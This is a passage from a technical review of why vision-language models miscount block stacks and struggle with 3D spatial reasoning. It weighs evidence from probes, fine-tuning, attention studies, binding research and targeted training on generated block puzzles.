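The evidence also comes entirely from open models, since outside researchers cannot access the visual features of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expect larger and commercial models to keep at least as much information as the small ones they probed. That is reasonable for simple shapes, but larger encoders do not reliably keep more fine detail. On the 48-by-48 grids, the probe got 81.6% of the cells right with the smaller encoder from Qwen3-VL's two- and four-billion-parameter versions, and only 72.3% with the larger encoder from the eight-billion-parameter version.

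## The explanation that the information arrives but is not used

A VLM could also fail because its language model doesn't compute the number of blocks of each colour, even though the features it receives contain enough information to work it out. This is plausible because the probe on Qwen3.5-27B's connector output counted colours far more accurately than the model itself. But a probe is a separate network, so a better test is to change only the language model.

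### Training only the language model

The testers behind the October 2026 set did this with Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned it on the same 800 objects as the later probes and used another 100 to choose the best version. None of the test objects was among them. The encoder and the connector stayed frozen. Even in the language model, the original parameters stayed the same, and the training only added small matrices to them, a method known as LoRA. A layer with parameter matrix W then uses

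W′ = W + 2BA

where A reduces the layer's input to 16 numbers and B expands them to full length again. Training adjusts only A and B.

After training, the share of objects with every colour count right rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. It was 66.8% when the pictures also had coordinate axes, which the training pictures lacked. For any test object, the language model received the same visual tokens before and after training. The training therefore added no information about the object and only changed how the language model used the tokens.

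This fine-tuned model was much worse at naming an object's most common colours from the pictures than from a written list of the true counts. The testers also gave it its own counts as text.

| What the fine-tuned model received | Most common colours correct |
|---|---|
| The two pictures | 35.0% |
| Its own colour counts as text, without pictures | 74.2% |
| The true colour counts as text, without pictures | 99.0% |

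Even for objects that the model had counted perfectly, it named the most common colours correctly 40.8% of the time from the pictures and 99.4% of the time from its own written counts. It could count the colours and find the largest count, but it usually failed when a question required both.

Fine-tuning did not cause this inconsistency. The colour that Qwen3.5-27B named as most common matched its own counts for 23.8% of objects before training and 36.8% afterwards. The twelve open models were also inconsistent about totals. Their answer for the total number of blocks equalled the sum of their own colour counts only 4.0% of the time, slightly less often than if answers from different objects had been paired at random. The models evidently don't find the total by adding up their colour counts.

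These results favour the explanation that the model receives the information but doesn't use it, though other explanations fit some of them. The language model may never have learned to extract counts from visual features. In that case, it learned a new skill from the 800 examples, and the underlying cause is a lack of training. If it learned from those examples to produce counts only in response to one particular question, that could also explain the 35.0%. As with the probe, patterns in the generator's objects may also have contributed to the results.

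The amount of computation in each answer also differs. When the model lists its counts, it writes them one at a time, and each can build on the text before it. When it names the most common colours without written reasoning, it has to work out and compare all the counts before it writes the first colour. A useful test would be to show the fine-tuned model the pictures and ask for the most common colours only after it has written out its counts. If it scored about 74%, the problem would be the missing written step.

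The fine-tuning results don't show what goes wrong inside the language model. Researchers have proposed four explanations: the model attends to the wrong patches, it fails to connect properties with the right objects, it loses visual information that words can't express, or it answers from prior knowledge.

### Attention on the wrong patches

A language model reads its visual tokens through attention, which works much like the weighted averages in the attention probe. In each layer, the model computes a list of numbers q at the current position in the text and a list kᵢ for each earlier token. The weight of token i is

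aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. Each layer performs several of these computations in parallel, in units called attention heads. If a question is about red blocks and the weights fall mostly on blue ones, the answer will be wrong even though the red blocks are in the features.

In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) traced which areas of a picture receive the most attention when a model judges relations such as "under" and "behind". They then adjusted the model's attention to the picture as it answered, without any training. This raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points on two sets of questions about such relations. Since the features and parameters stayed the same, the models must already have had much of the necessary information.

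*Attention in Space* (2026) found that, in several model families, only a few attention heads specialised in spatial tasks. Switching these heads off lowered accuracy, and strengthening them raised it.

*Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attention may neglect position when the numbers that encode a visual token's content are much larger than those that encode its position. Content then dominates the product q · kᵢ, and position hardly affects the weights. Scaling the tokens to a standard size improved spatial reasoning in the paper's experiments. The problem could be especially serious for block stacks, because two blue cubes differ in little except position.

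A model can attend to the right place and still be wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that the deeper layers of VLMs reliably attend to the small regions that contain the evidence, often even when the answer is incorrect. A model might also answer correctly while attending mostly to empty parts of the picture, because some VLMs spread information about the layout of objects over many visual tokens, including those for the background. Where a model attends is therefore weak evidence of why it gave its answer, unless changing the attention also changes the answer.

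### Binding a colour to the right block

To count red blocks, a model has to connect each patch of red with a particular block and keep that block separate from its neighbours. Researchers call this binding. A model that fails at binding might detect two colours, red and blue, and nine cubes, but fail to match the colours to the right cubes.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether vision encoders hold information about which image patches belong to the same object. Their probe predicts this from the features of two patches. It worked on several encoders, and best on DINOv2. They did not establish that models that encode this information better also do better at other tasks.

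The signal also has a limited range. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probability of recognising two patches as parts of one object falls with the distance x between them, roughly as

P(x) = c + b · exp(−x/ℓ)

where c is the level at which it settles and ℓ sets how quickly it falls. The short distances within a single cube should cause little trouble. But the signal separates two objects of the same kind less reliably than two objects of different kinds, and it tends to group parts with their wholes. A stack of identical cubes could be a hard case on both counts. Occlusion made no difference once Singal took object size into account.

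If the features don't distinguish neighbouring cubes, the fault lies in the encoder. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) shows that a failure to read information from the features can easily be mistaken for such a fault. Probes that averaged all patches did poorly at matching colours with shapes in cluttered pictures, but a probe that learned to select the relevant patches could recover the matches from the same frozen features. A language model can also select patches, through attention, so binding and attention faults may be hard to tell apart.

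*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the language model inside a VLM also binds each object's location to the word for that object, by adding a component to the word's internal representation. The paper traces some failures to wrong locations at this step, caused by a weak encoder or poor integration of picture and text. This method suits a question about a lamp and a table, but when nine cubes are all called "block", the model has no separate words to attach their locations to.

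If a model sees the right number of blocks but makes a binding error by assigning some to the wrong colour, each extra block counted in one colour should mean one too few in another. Among the colours present in an object, the twelve open models in the October 2026 set counted too many blocks 52.7% of the time and too few 14.8% of the time. Mixed-up colours alone cannot produce that imbalance. A different kind of binding error, in which a model treats two views or two faces of one block as separate blocks, might produce it.

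### What words cannot express

*Baby Vision* (Chen et al.) argues that VLMs translate pictures into language before reasoning about them and lose whatever is hard to put into words. It calls this the verbalization bottleneck. For example, the translation keeps "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of an edge.

Chen and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from reading models' wrong answers. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro had to choose the side view of a block structure. It described the outline as columns with heights of 4, 4, 3 and 2 and chose the wrong option. They attribute this to reasoning about heights in words while ignoring the structure. But a correct list of heights would have been enough to choose the right outline, so the model may simply have misread the structure.

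Chen and colleagues take a training experiment as further support. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 1,400 visual puzzles, rewarding correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that the training mainly improves reasoning in words, which helps little with following a winding line. Results within that category were mixed, with the score on metro maps rising by 8.3 points and the score on connecting lines falling by 8.8. Block counting rose from 7.6% to 9.1%, a gain equivalent to about a third of one question.

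If words are what limits VLMs, models that answer with pictures should do better. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators by asking them to mark the solution on the original picture. The best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, was right 18.3% of the time, and none of the three solved any mazes. Nano Banana Pro counted blocks correctly in 4 of 15 attempts, but 15 attempts are too few to support a conclusion. The generators are also different models from the VLMs, so their failures could have other causes.

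The strict form of this account does not fit how VLMs work. The visual tokens remain in the sequence while the model writes, so it can use them for every word and doesn't have to rely on a description. The account also fits block stacks poorly, because a height map completely describes a stack without gaps in only a few numbers. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-27B gave all the colour counts in text for 68.6% of objects without written reasoning, so answering in words can't be what prevented it from doing so before.

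A weaker form of this explanation is still plausible. Training on text answers may give a language model little practice in using details that people rarely write down. If so, more training on those details should help, without changing the model's design.

### Prior knowledge over the picture

A model may also answer from what it has learned about familiar objects instead of from the image. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The five models tested, all from 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, without tools, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones that would be correct for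 the originals. Accuracy was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg.

The vision encoder is probably not the cause of the errors about legs, because a simple probe on the features of other models' vision encoders counted legs with 95.26% accuracy.

Vo and colleagues then removed the background from the pictures. Average accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the usual fact fell to 35.12%, so the background had evidently prompted many of the wrong answers. But correct answers replaced only about half of the wrong answers that disappeared. Different mistakes replaced the rest, which means that prior knowledge had partly hidden a weakness in counting.

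Expectations can come from the picture itself as well as from memorised facts, so this explanation could apply even to a randomly generated block stack, whose cube count no model has memorised. Vo and colleagues made grids in which the number of circles or tally marks in a cell increased regularly from the edge to the centre, and then changed one cell. When asked about that cell, the models gave the correct number 22.44% of the time and the number that fitted the pattern 43.45% of the time. A model might similarly misread a stack by counting a single shorter column among two-cube columns as two cubes high.

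The wording of a question can create expectations too. In the October 2026 set, the models reported at least one block for 22.0% of the colours that an object did not contain. When the testers asked about each colour separately, the rate rose to 50.3%. Asking how many purple blocks there are seems to have made the models more likely to report some.

The testers also suspected that the example answer in their instructions was causing errors, because it added up to 28 blocks although no object had more than 15. They replaced it with an example of 11 blocks. Qwen3.5-27B then overcounted 29.8% of the colours present, down from 40.6%, but still got every colour right for only 5.0% of objects. The original example had raised the counts, but it was not the main cause of the failure.

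### Looking for the fault inside one model

In *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?* (May 2026), Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma tried to find the layer at which spatial information is lost. They used computer-generated pictures of cluttered rooms and asked, for example, which objects would become fully visible if another object were removed. Six models scored between 6% and 45% on three kinds of question about hidden objects, but between 53% and 97% at planning how to swap visible objects into a given order.

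The researchers then examined 163 wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They first measured attention to three parts of each picture: the object named in the question, the nearby region at the correct depth for the answer, and everything else. The region at the correct depth received less than 5% of the attention, and everything else received about 80%. Maheshwari and colleagues compare these shares with one third, as if the three parts were equally large. But if the correct region covers 4% of the picture, even attention would give it 4%, so the figures don't establish that the model avoids that region. Comparing the wrong answers with correct ones would be more informative, but the study gives only individual examples of correct answers.

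Their second method, activation patching, tests what affects the answer. The researchers replaced the patches for part of the picture with random noise, which usually made the model's original answer less probable. They then put back the original, undamaged numbers at one stage of the model and measured how much of the probability returned:

recovery = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_original − p_damaged)

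A recovery of 1 means that restoring a stage fully undoes the damage. Recovery was close to 1 throughout the vision encoder, fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the connector, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that spatial information becomes inaccessible at the connector.

That conclusion does not follow from the measurements. The language model receives the connector's output, so restoring all of that output should make the model behave exactly as it did originally, even if the connector discards half of the information. In a model with a single route, the recovery would be 1 at every stage. A lower value means that damaged information still arrived by another route, or that the restoration was incomplete. Qwen3-VL has a side route from earlier encoder layers, with three connectors of its own. This may not explain the whole pattern,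 because restoring a late encoder layer also leaves some of the side route's features damaged, yet the recovery there was almost complete. Restoring all four connectors at once would help to settle this.

The method also measures whether the model returns to its original answer, which was wrong in all 163 cases, so it can't show where the information needed for the right answer was lost. The probes on Qwen3.5-27B did test for correct information, and they detected about as much after the connector as before it. But that was a different model and task, so the connector in Qwen3-VL-8B could still be losing the information.

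Maheshwari and colleagues also found that adding noise over the named object affected the answer more than adding it over the region at the right depth. The two areas can differ in size, which might explain some of this effect. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) controls for size. Whenever it replaces an object's visual tokens with an average token, it also separately replaces the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

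### Telling the versions apart

The four accounts predict different mistakes and different remedies.

| Account | Expected mistakes | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the wrong patches | Counts that fit another part of the picture | Directing attention to the right patches |
| Failed binding | Colours swapped between blocks, or one block counted as two | Separating the blocks |
| Loss of what words can't express | Errors in exact shape and position, but not in nameable facts | Answering by marking the picture |
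| Prior knowledge | The usual answer, or one that fits a pattern | Removing the cues that suggest it |

None of these studies tests all four accounts on the same model and pictures. Several of the remedies could also work for more than one reason. Removing the background takes away cues to a familiar answer and leaves fewer irrelevant areas for the model to attend to. Showing the blocks as separate flat tiles makes binding easier and removes occlusion.

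The objects from the October 2026 set would allow a direct comparison, because the generator records the place and colour of every block. Researchers could restrict the model's attention to the patches that show red blocks and ask how many there are. If attention is the main fault, the count should become correct. If binding is the main fault, the model should still make mistakes where red blocks touch or appear in both views, but not where they stand apart. If the model relies on expectations, its answers should stay close to the typical number of red blocks. Asking the model to put a dot on each red block would test whether words are the problem, if it can also draw.

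## The explanation that models lack a step from 2D picture to 3D structure

A VLM could read every face and colour in a drawing correctly and still fail to locate the blocks in space. To locate them, it would have to convert positions on the page into a three-dimensional description, such as a list of blocks with coordinates. It could then look things up in that description or rotate it to get the view from another side. Some researchers think VLMs never build such a description and rely on rules about the flat picture instead.

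### Taking higher on the page for higher in space

Tong and colleagues noticed one such rule in 3D Maze, a game in their collection. When asked to order green cubes by height, models often took the cube nearer the top of the picture to be the higher one.

In an isometric drawing, a block's vertical position on the page is z − (x + y)/2, so it depends on depth as well as height. If block A is h levels higher than block B and n squares nearer the viewer, counting squares to the right and forward together, A appears h − n/2 cube edges above B on the page. The rule that the block higher on the page is higher in the scene therefore works only if n is less than 2h. The two blocks are level on the page when n equals 2h, and their order is reversed when n is greater.

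For example, a second-level block at (3, 3, 2) is one level higher and four squares nearer than a floor block at (1, 1, 1). The second-level block appears one cube edge lower on the page, so applying the rule gives the wrong answer that the floor block is higher.

The rule works well on small stacks. In a three-by-three-by-three grid, it gives the right order for 87% of all pairs of positions on different levels and the wrong order for 4%. On a five-by-five floor with two levels, those figures are 70% and 20%. If a model learned mostly from pictures of small stacks, the rule would seldom fail on its training data.

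The same rule could also produce wrong counts. On a two-by-two floor, the back left floor block appears one cube edge higher than the front right one. A model that places it on the second level might add a supporting block underneath and overcount by one.

Tong and colleagues found the error by reading answers and don't report how often it occurred. A tester could measure it by comparing accuracy on pairs of cubes whose order on the page matches their true order with accuracy on pairs where it doesn't. A model that judges true order by order on the page should get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second wrong.

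### Shortcuts in pictures of rooms

*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, October 2026) describes similar shortcuts with photographs of real rooms. The test has 3,862 questions about 182 indoor scenes. Some are about the room as it is, and others are about what would change if someone moved or removed an object, or if the whole room had been turned around the camera. The pictures never show the result of these changes. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for random guessing.

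In the failures that Li, Su and colleagues examine, some models used left and right in the picture instead of working out the layout of the floor. When the room turned, some swapped left and right. When a table moved, models didn't account for the mouse on it moving too. The researchers conclude that current models lack a "persistent, manipulable scene representation". Their examples illustrate this, but they are a few selected cases and can't show how common each shortcut is.

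Qwen3-VL-4B was right 49.2% of the time when a question asked for a direction as seen from the camera, but only 6.0% of the time when it asked for a direction from the position of an object in the room. Guessing would have scored far higher than 6.0%, so the model must have tended to give particular wrong answers. It may have been giving the direction as seen from the camera, although the researchers don't report checking this.

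Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.4% on questions about turning the whole room and only 45.3% on questions about changing one object. This seems to contradict the conclusion that models lack a description of the room that they can turn, since such models should find the first kind of question especially hard. But the room always turns by a multiple of 90 degrees, so a model can answer by applying a rule about words. If a lamp is directly behind a chair as the camera sees it, a quarter turn clockwise puts the lamp to the right of the chair. The model needs the original direction but no map of the room. Questions about moving one object often also require distances, which the rule doesn't supply.

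### Looking from another side

Questions about other viewpoints test the claim more directly. *Seeing Through Their Eyes* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2024) found that all 12 VLMs tested did much worse when a question required taking another person's viewpoint. A model's skill at detecting objects did little to predict its performance on these questions.

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) split the problem into smaller parts and tested 43 models. In one group of questions, the model sees a picture of two objects on a tabletop and must identify how they are arranged in it, or how they would appear from the back or from one side. The table converts the published chance-corrected scores to approximate accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

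| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right in the picture | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| In front or behind in the picture | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Nearer or farther, seen from the back | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Left or right, seen from one side | 69% | 58% | 95% |
| The same, with the original arrangement stated in words | 77% | 69% | 95% |

Both models did much worse on side views than on the back view. For the back view, a model only has to swap "nearer" and "farther", but for a side view it has to convert them into "left" and "right".

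In the last row, the prompt states which object is nearer in the original picture, so the model doesn't have to extract any depth from the image. Both models improved but remained far below people. They evidently had trouble rotating an arrangement even when they had a correct description of it, which a missing step from picture to description can't explain.

Some models also answered from the camera's viewpoint when the question asked for a different one. When asked which way a person had turned their head between two photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 97% of the time from the viewer's perspective but only 17% of the time from the person's own. GPT-5 scored 81% and 78% on the same two questions, so not all VLMs make this error consistently.

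*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models give the camera's view when asked for someone else's. The model must say what a monkey sees from the other side of a card, and one of the wrong options is what the camera sees. The card is flat, so the task involves very little depth. A model that fails it has trouble changing viewpoint but may not have trouble reading 3D structure.

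Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues also left out height, so their results don't measure how well models read stacks. *PURESPACE*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, uses solids that are closer to stacks, with several levels, each smaller than the one below. The model has to recognise a solid after it is rotated, pick its top view, or find the piece that would complete it to a cube. On the easier version, GPT-5 scored 38.6% overall and people scored 97.1%, while guessing would score about 25%.

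### Supplying the missing description

If VLMs fail because they lack a 3D description, supplying one should help. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small separate network to extract the height and corner coordinates of each level from the picture. A language model then identified which view the question needed, and a graphics program drew it. The VLM only had to find the option that matched the drawing. With this help, GPT-5's score rose from 38.6% to 95.3% on the easier questions and from 34.5% to 80.9% on the harder ones.

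They conclude that VLMs fail because they represent shapes poorly, not because they can't reason. The results support only part of this. An accurate description clearly makes the puzzles solvable, but the VLM never used the description itself. The graphics program rotated the solid, and the VLM compared flat pictures.

Li, Su and colleagues found better evidence for a missing conversion step. They added a written 3D description of the original room, but the model still had to work out the effect of a change. Accuracy rose by an average of 30.7 percentage points for the commercial models and 10.9 for the general open models, but fell by 3.3 for models specialised in spatial tasks. The commercial models could evidently do much of the reasoning once they had the 3D structure.

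The form of the added information also matters. When Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues placed a depth map (a picture in which brightness or colour indicates distance) beside the original image, accuracy fell for nearly every model they tried this on. The models may never have learned to read such maps.

*Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (2025) proposes rewriting a question about a different viewpoint as one about the camera's view, so that the VLM does not have to change its viewpoint.

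### Adding front, left and top views to a block stack

Zhan and colleagues give the most detailed argument that models are missing a step in block counting. Their probe counted blocks from frozen features better than any untrained VLM did. They then gave the models the picture along with a written description of the stack's front, left and top views.

| Model | Picture only | Picture and written views |
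|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 15.0% | 10.8% |

The paper presents the gains as evidence that the models can reason well enough but lack a stable description to reason from. The strength of this evidence depends on what the written views contained, but the paper says only that they were "generated from image descriptions".

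According to the appendix, each view in the training material is a list of blocks with x, y and z coordinates. One version also includes blocks not visible from that side and marks them as hidden. If the added descriptions had this format, a single list could include every block in the stack, and the model would only have to count the entries. Gemini 3 Pro should be able to count a list of at most 38 blocks, so its score of 43.8% makes this less likely. But the descriptions may have contained mistakes, which would lower the score even if they listed every block.

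Even a description that doesn't reveal the total converts the picture to 3D structure for the model. It would help a model that can't make this conversion, but also one that has poor visual features or attends to the wrong patches. The test therefore shows that the models failed before the final count, but not at which step.

Zhan and colleagues also asked models to work out the three views themselves, with a worked example to follow. Only the strongest commercial models improved, and not by much, while most open models got worse. This fits the idea that the models can't produce the views. However, the worked example for block counting describes the left-hand column first as empty and later as having blocks at the back. This contradiction may have caused some of the poor results.

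### Training a model to work out the views first

The researchers then trained a model, 3ViewSense, to do the conversion. Let *I* be the picture, *q* the question, *a* an answer and *V* a set of front, left and top views. The probability of an answer is

P(*a* | *I*, *q*) = Σ P(*a* | *V*, *I*, *q*) · P(*V* | *I*, *q*)

where the sum runs over all possible sets of views. Each set contributes according to how probable it is, given the picture. Since there are too many sets to consider, the method uses only the most probable one:

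V̂ = the *V* that maximises P(*V* | *I*, *q*)

a* = the *a* that maximises P(*a* | V̂, *I*, *q*)

The first formula is true of any intermediate description, so it doesn't justify choosing these three views in particular. The second step also discards uncertainty. If a tower might hide a pile of blocks, the method picks one possibility and treats it as certain.

The stack in the worked example shows how the procedure should go. Its height map has the rows 0 1 1, 0 1 1 and 0 2 0, from back to front. First, the model works out the views:

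- From the front, the columns are 0, 2 and 1 blocks high, from left to right.
- From the left, they are 1, 1 and 2 blocks high, from back to front.
- From above, five squares have blocks on them: two in the back row, two in the middle row and one in the front row.

Next, it combines them by giving each occupied square the smaller of its file's height in the front view and its row's height in the left view. This height is 1 for the four squares in the back and middle rows and 2 for the square in the front row, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6.

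All the difficult perception happens in the first step. If the model misreads the back row as two blocks high from the left, the second step gives 2 for one of that row's squares, and the total becomes 7.

The researchers started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and trained it in three rounds:

1. It learned to write out the three views of a scene from one picture, using 19,544 examples.
2. It learned to reason from the views to an answer, using 21,000 examples. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reasoning after receiving the true views and the correct answer.
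3. It practised on 30,000 questions with reinforcement learning, a method that makes responses more likely if they earn a high reward.

In the third round, the model wrote eight responses to each question. The training program gave response *i* a reward Rᵢ and calculated

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward for the eight responses and σ is their standard deviation. A small constant prevents division by zero. The program made responses with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. One version of the model got a reward only for the exact answer. The other got partial credit for counts, losing 0.2 for each block it was off.

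| Model | Neat stacks | Scattered blocks | MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2% | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| After the first two rounds | 33.4% | 31.1% | 34.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, exact answers only | 95.0% | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, partial credit | 94.4% | 38.7% | 38.9% |

MindCube is a separate test of whether models can understand a scene from a few views. The training also shortened the answers. On neat stacks, the average length fell from about 10,200 tokens to fewer than 400.

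### How much the training proves

The first two training rounds, which taught the model to work out the views and reason from them, raised its score on neat stacks by 27 points. Reinforcement learning added another 62. Its reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could earn it even when its views were wrong. Zhan and colleagues don't report how often the views were right before or after this round. They also didn't apply reinforcement learning to a model that had learned to answer directly, a comparison that would have shown whether the views were necessary.

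The researchers did make that comparison without reinforcement learning. They trained one model to reason through the views and another on only the final answers to the same questions. On the researchers' own tests, the answer-only model averaged 80.3% on scenes like those in training, compared with 70.3% for the reasoning model. On unfamiliar scenes, it averaged 49.8%, compared with 46.6%. These averages include questions other than block counting, but a model evidently doesn't have to write out the views to learn such tasks.

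On ViewSpatial, an outside test of spatial questions, the untrained model scored 35.5%, the model that used the views scored 34.1%, and the answer-only model scored 7.2%. The views therefore preserved an ability without improving it, though Zhan and colleagues take the gap between the two trained models as a sign that reasoning through views carries over to new tasks. The answer-only model scored so far below chance that it may have stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly.

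Another concern is that all the training stacks met the uniqueness condition, under which the three views determine every column height. Taking the smaller of the two heights for each square therefore always gave the right total. On the stack with rows 2 1 and 1 2, which the condition excludes, the same rule gives 8 blocks, but the isometric drawing shows that there are 6. Testing 3ViewSense on such stacks would show whether it reads the picture or applies a rule that happens to work for its training data.

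A high score on familiar puzzles is weak evidence that a model has a general 3D description. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on rotation puzzles, and it got 96.6% of the easier ones right. On puzzles about the same kind of solid, it scored 34.1% for top views and 22.5% for completion, close to guessing. A network trained on top views transferred some of its skill, scoring 70.3% on completion.

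The smaller gains on unfamiliar scenes suggest that 3ViewSense also learned much that applies only to neat stacks. Its exact-answer version was no better at counting scattered blocks than InternVL3.5-4B, a model of similar size without this training, which scored 33.1%. Its best MindCube score was about the same as the 38.5% scored by SpatialLadder-3B, an earlier model trained for spatial tasks. The gain was larger on realistic pictures of separate objects, where accuracy at giving their relative positions rose from 46.7% to 76.1%, mostly before reinforcement learning.

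The improvement on MindCube may not come from the three views. Li, Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-4B on their room questions, without front, left and top views, and its score on 292 MindCube questions rose from 31.2% to 45.2%. They used a different selection of MindCube questions, so the sizes of the two gains can't be compared. Still, reinforcement learning on spatial questions can evidently help on this test without the views.

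### How this differs from unused features

The idea of a missing 3D step overlaps with the idea that the language model doesn't use the visual features it receives. In their main argument, Zhan and colleagues write of a missing description, but in their appendix they write of a language model that fails to use the available features.

If the features contain enough information to work out the structure but the language model doesn't do so, the two ideas coincide, because a missing conversion step is one way of not using the features. The training results of Li, Su and colleagues fit this. They froze the vision encoder and trained the connector and small additions to the language model. Qwen3-VL-4B's average on questions about unchanged rooms rose from 39.9% to 76.7%, so the encoder must already have supplied much of the information the model needed.

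A model that attends to the wrong patches could fail on any question, even one about the colour of a visible block. If only the 3D step is missing, the model should do well on questions that can be answered from the flat picture and fail on those that need depth or another viewpoint. GPT-5's results on pairs of objects roughly follow this second pattern.

A missing 3D step can't be the only reason models misread block stacks, at least crowded ones. In Rim and colleagues' scenes, models often miscounted even the visible objects. Counting those requires separating the objects in the picture but not working out their coordinates in space, so something goes wrong before any 3D step.

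The pattern of wrong answers could show whether a model has a 3D description of a stack. If a model uses a single, incorrect description, its wrong answers should agree with one another. For example, if the description makes one column a block too high, the model's total, height map and side view should all include the extra block. In the October 2026 set of voxel tasks, the open models' totals matched the sum of their own colour counts only 4.0% of the time, so they were evidently not taking both answers from one description. But the testers asked the two questions separately, so a model might have built a different description each time.

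## The explanation from training data, and what targeted training repairs

Vision-language models may fail to turn a picture of a block stack into a 3D structure because few of their training images came with an exact record of where each object was. On this view, nothing in the models' design prevents them from learning to do it.

*Pursuing Minimal Sufficiency in Spatial Reasoning* (2025) argues that VLMs learn mostly from 2D data and so lack the geometric knowledge needed to perceive layout and depth. *SpatiaLab* (2026) adds that their early training focuses on captions and object recognition, and includes little explicit teaching about which objects hide others or how a shape's appearance changes as it turns. Data that teaches these things is scarce partly because it is hard to produce. Ryu and colleagues point out that exact 3D labels for photographs take a lot of human work, and that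 labels from automatic tools contain many errors. A program that draws block stacks can label them perfectly with almost no human work.

The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models from scratch, one with many such pictures and one without. That would be expensive, so researchers give existing models some extra training instead. If the explanation is right, a modest amount of relevant material should produce large gains. If the models learn a general skill, they should also improve on spatial tasks they weren't trained on.

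*Defining and Evaluating Visual Language Models' Basic Spatial Abilities* (2025) attributes only part of the problem to data. It reports that training with examples helps only somewhat, and argues that VLMs also need dedicated components for simulating movement in space.

### Training on block puzzles

Ryu and colleagues tested the first prediction in September 2026 with SpatialBlock-15k, their set of 15,000 computer-generated puzzles, split equally among flat views, turned stacks and joined stacks. Some puzzles use colour as a clue. It shows how far back each block is in the flat views, which block to follow in the turned stacks, and where the two stacks overlap in the joined stacks.

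The researchers trained two versions of each model. One learned to give only the letter of the correct option. The other had light fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote out its reasoning and produced five responses to each puzzle. Each response could score one point for the correct option, one for the required format and one for an acceptable length.

The table shows results before and after training for the versions that answer directly. MindCube uses real scenes shown from a few views, and MMSI-Bench uses spatial questions about several pictures at once.

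| Model | Block test | MindCube | MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.9% → 94.8% | 39.1% → 49.1% | 26.1% → 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.8% → 95.0% | 31.3% → 48.8% | 27.4% → 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17.0% → 95.7% | 26.2% → 51.3% | 27.1% → 27.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.0% → 97.2% | 32.1% → 51.4% | 27.0% → 27.3% |

On the block test, all four small models scored about as well as people, who averaged 95%. The models needed at most one pass through the training puzzles and no new components. The ordinary design of a VLM is evidently good enough for at least these tasks and the block counting that 3ViewSense learned.

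The block scores may be slightly too high, because Ryu and colleagues chose which version of each directly trained model to keep by its test accuracy. This favours versions that scored well by luck, but it can't explain a gain of 65 points or more.

A more serious concern is that the test stacks may closely resemble the training stacks. A three-by-three grid with one to four blocks on each square allows 262,144 height maps. In an isometric drawing, a column's top is hidden if the column diagonally in front of it is taller, and at most 32,000 of these maps have no tops hidden this way. Ryu and colleagues left out stacks with severe occlusion, so 15,000 puzzles could cover a large share of the remaining stacks.

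They also checked whether the models had just memorised how stacks look from one camera position. All the training pictures used a 45-degree viewing angle. Accuracy stayed about the same when they redrew the test puzzles at 30 and 60 degrees, so they conclude that the models had learned the underlying structure.

The check rules out a method that depends on exact proportions in the picture. But changing the camera angle keeps the columns in the same order and most of the same faces visible, so a rule about which faces appear next to each other could still work. Stacks on a larger grid would be a harder test.

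### What carried over to other tasks

The models gained 10 to 25 points on MindCube. Although they started between 26% and 39%, they all finished within three points of one another, at about the level of Gemini 2.5 Flash (51.0%). They may all have learned to answer the same portion of the questions. Ryu and colleagues observe that the directly trained models do best on questions that involve 90-degree turns, which are also common in the block puzzles.

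On MMSI-Bench, the same models gained at most two points. Even on a test with 1,000 questions, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The versions that write out their reasoning gained slightly more, between 0.8 and 3.1 points.

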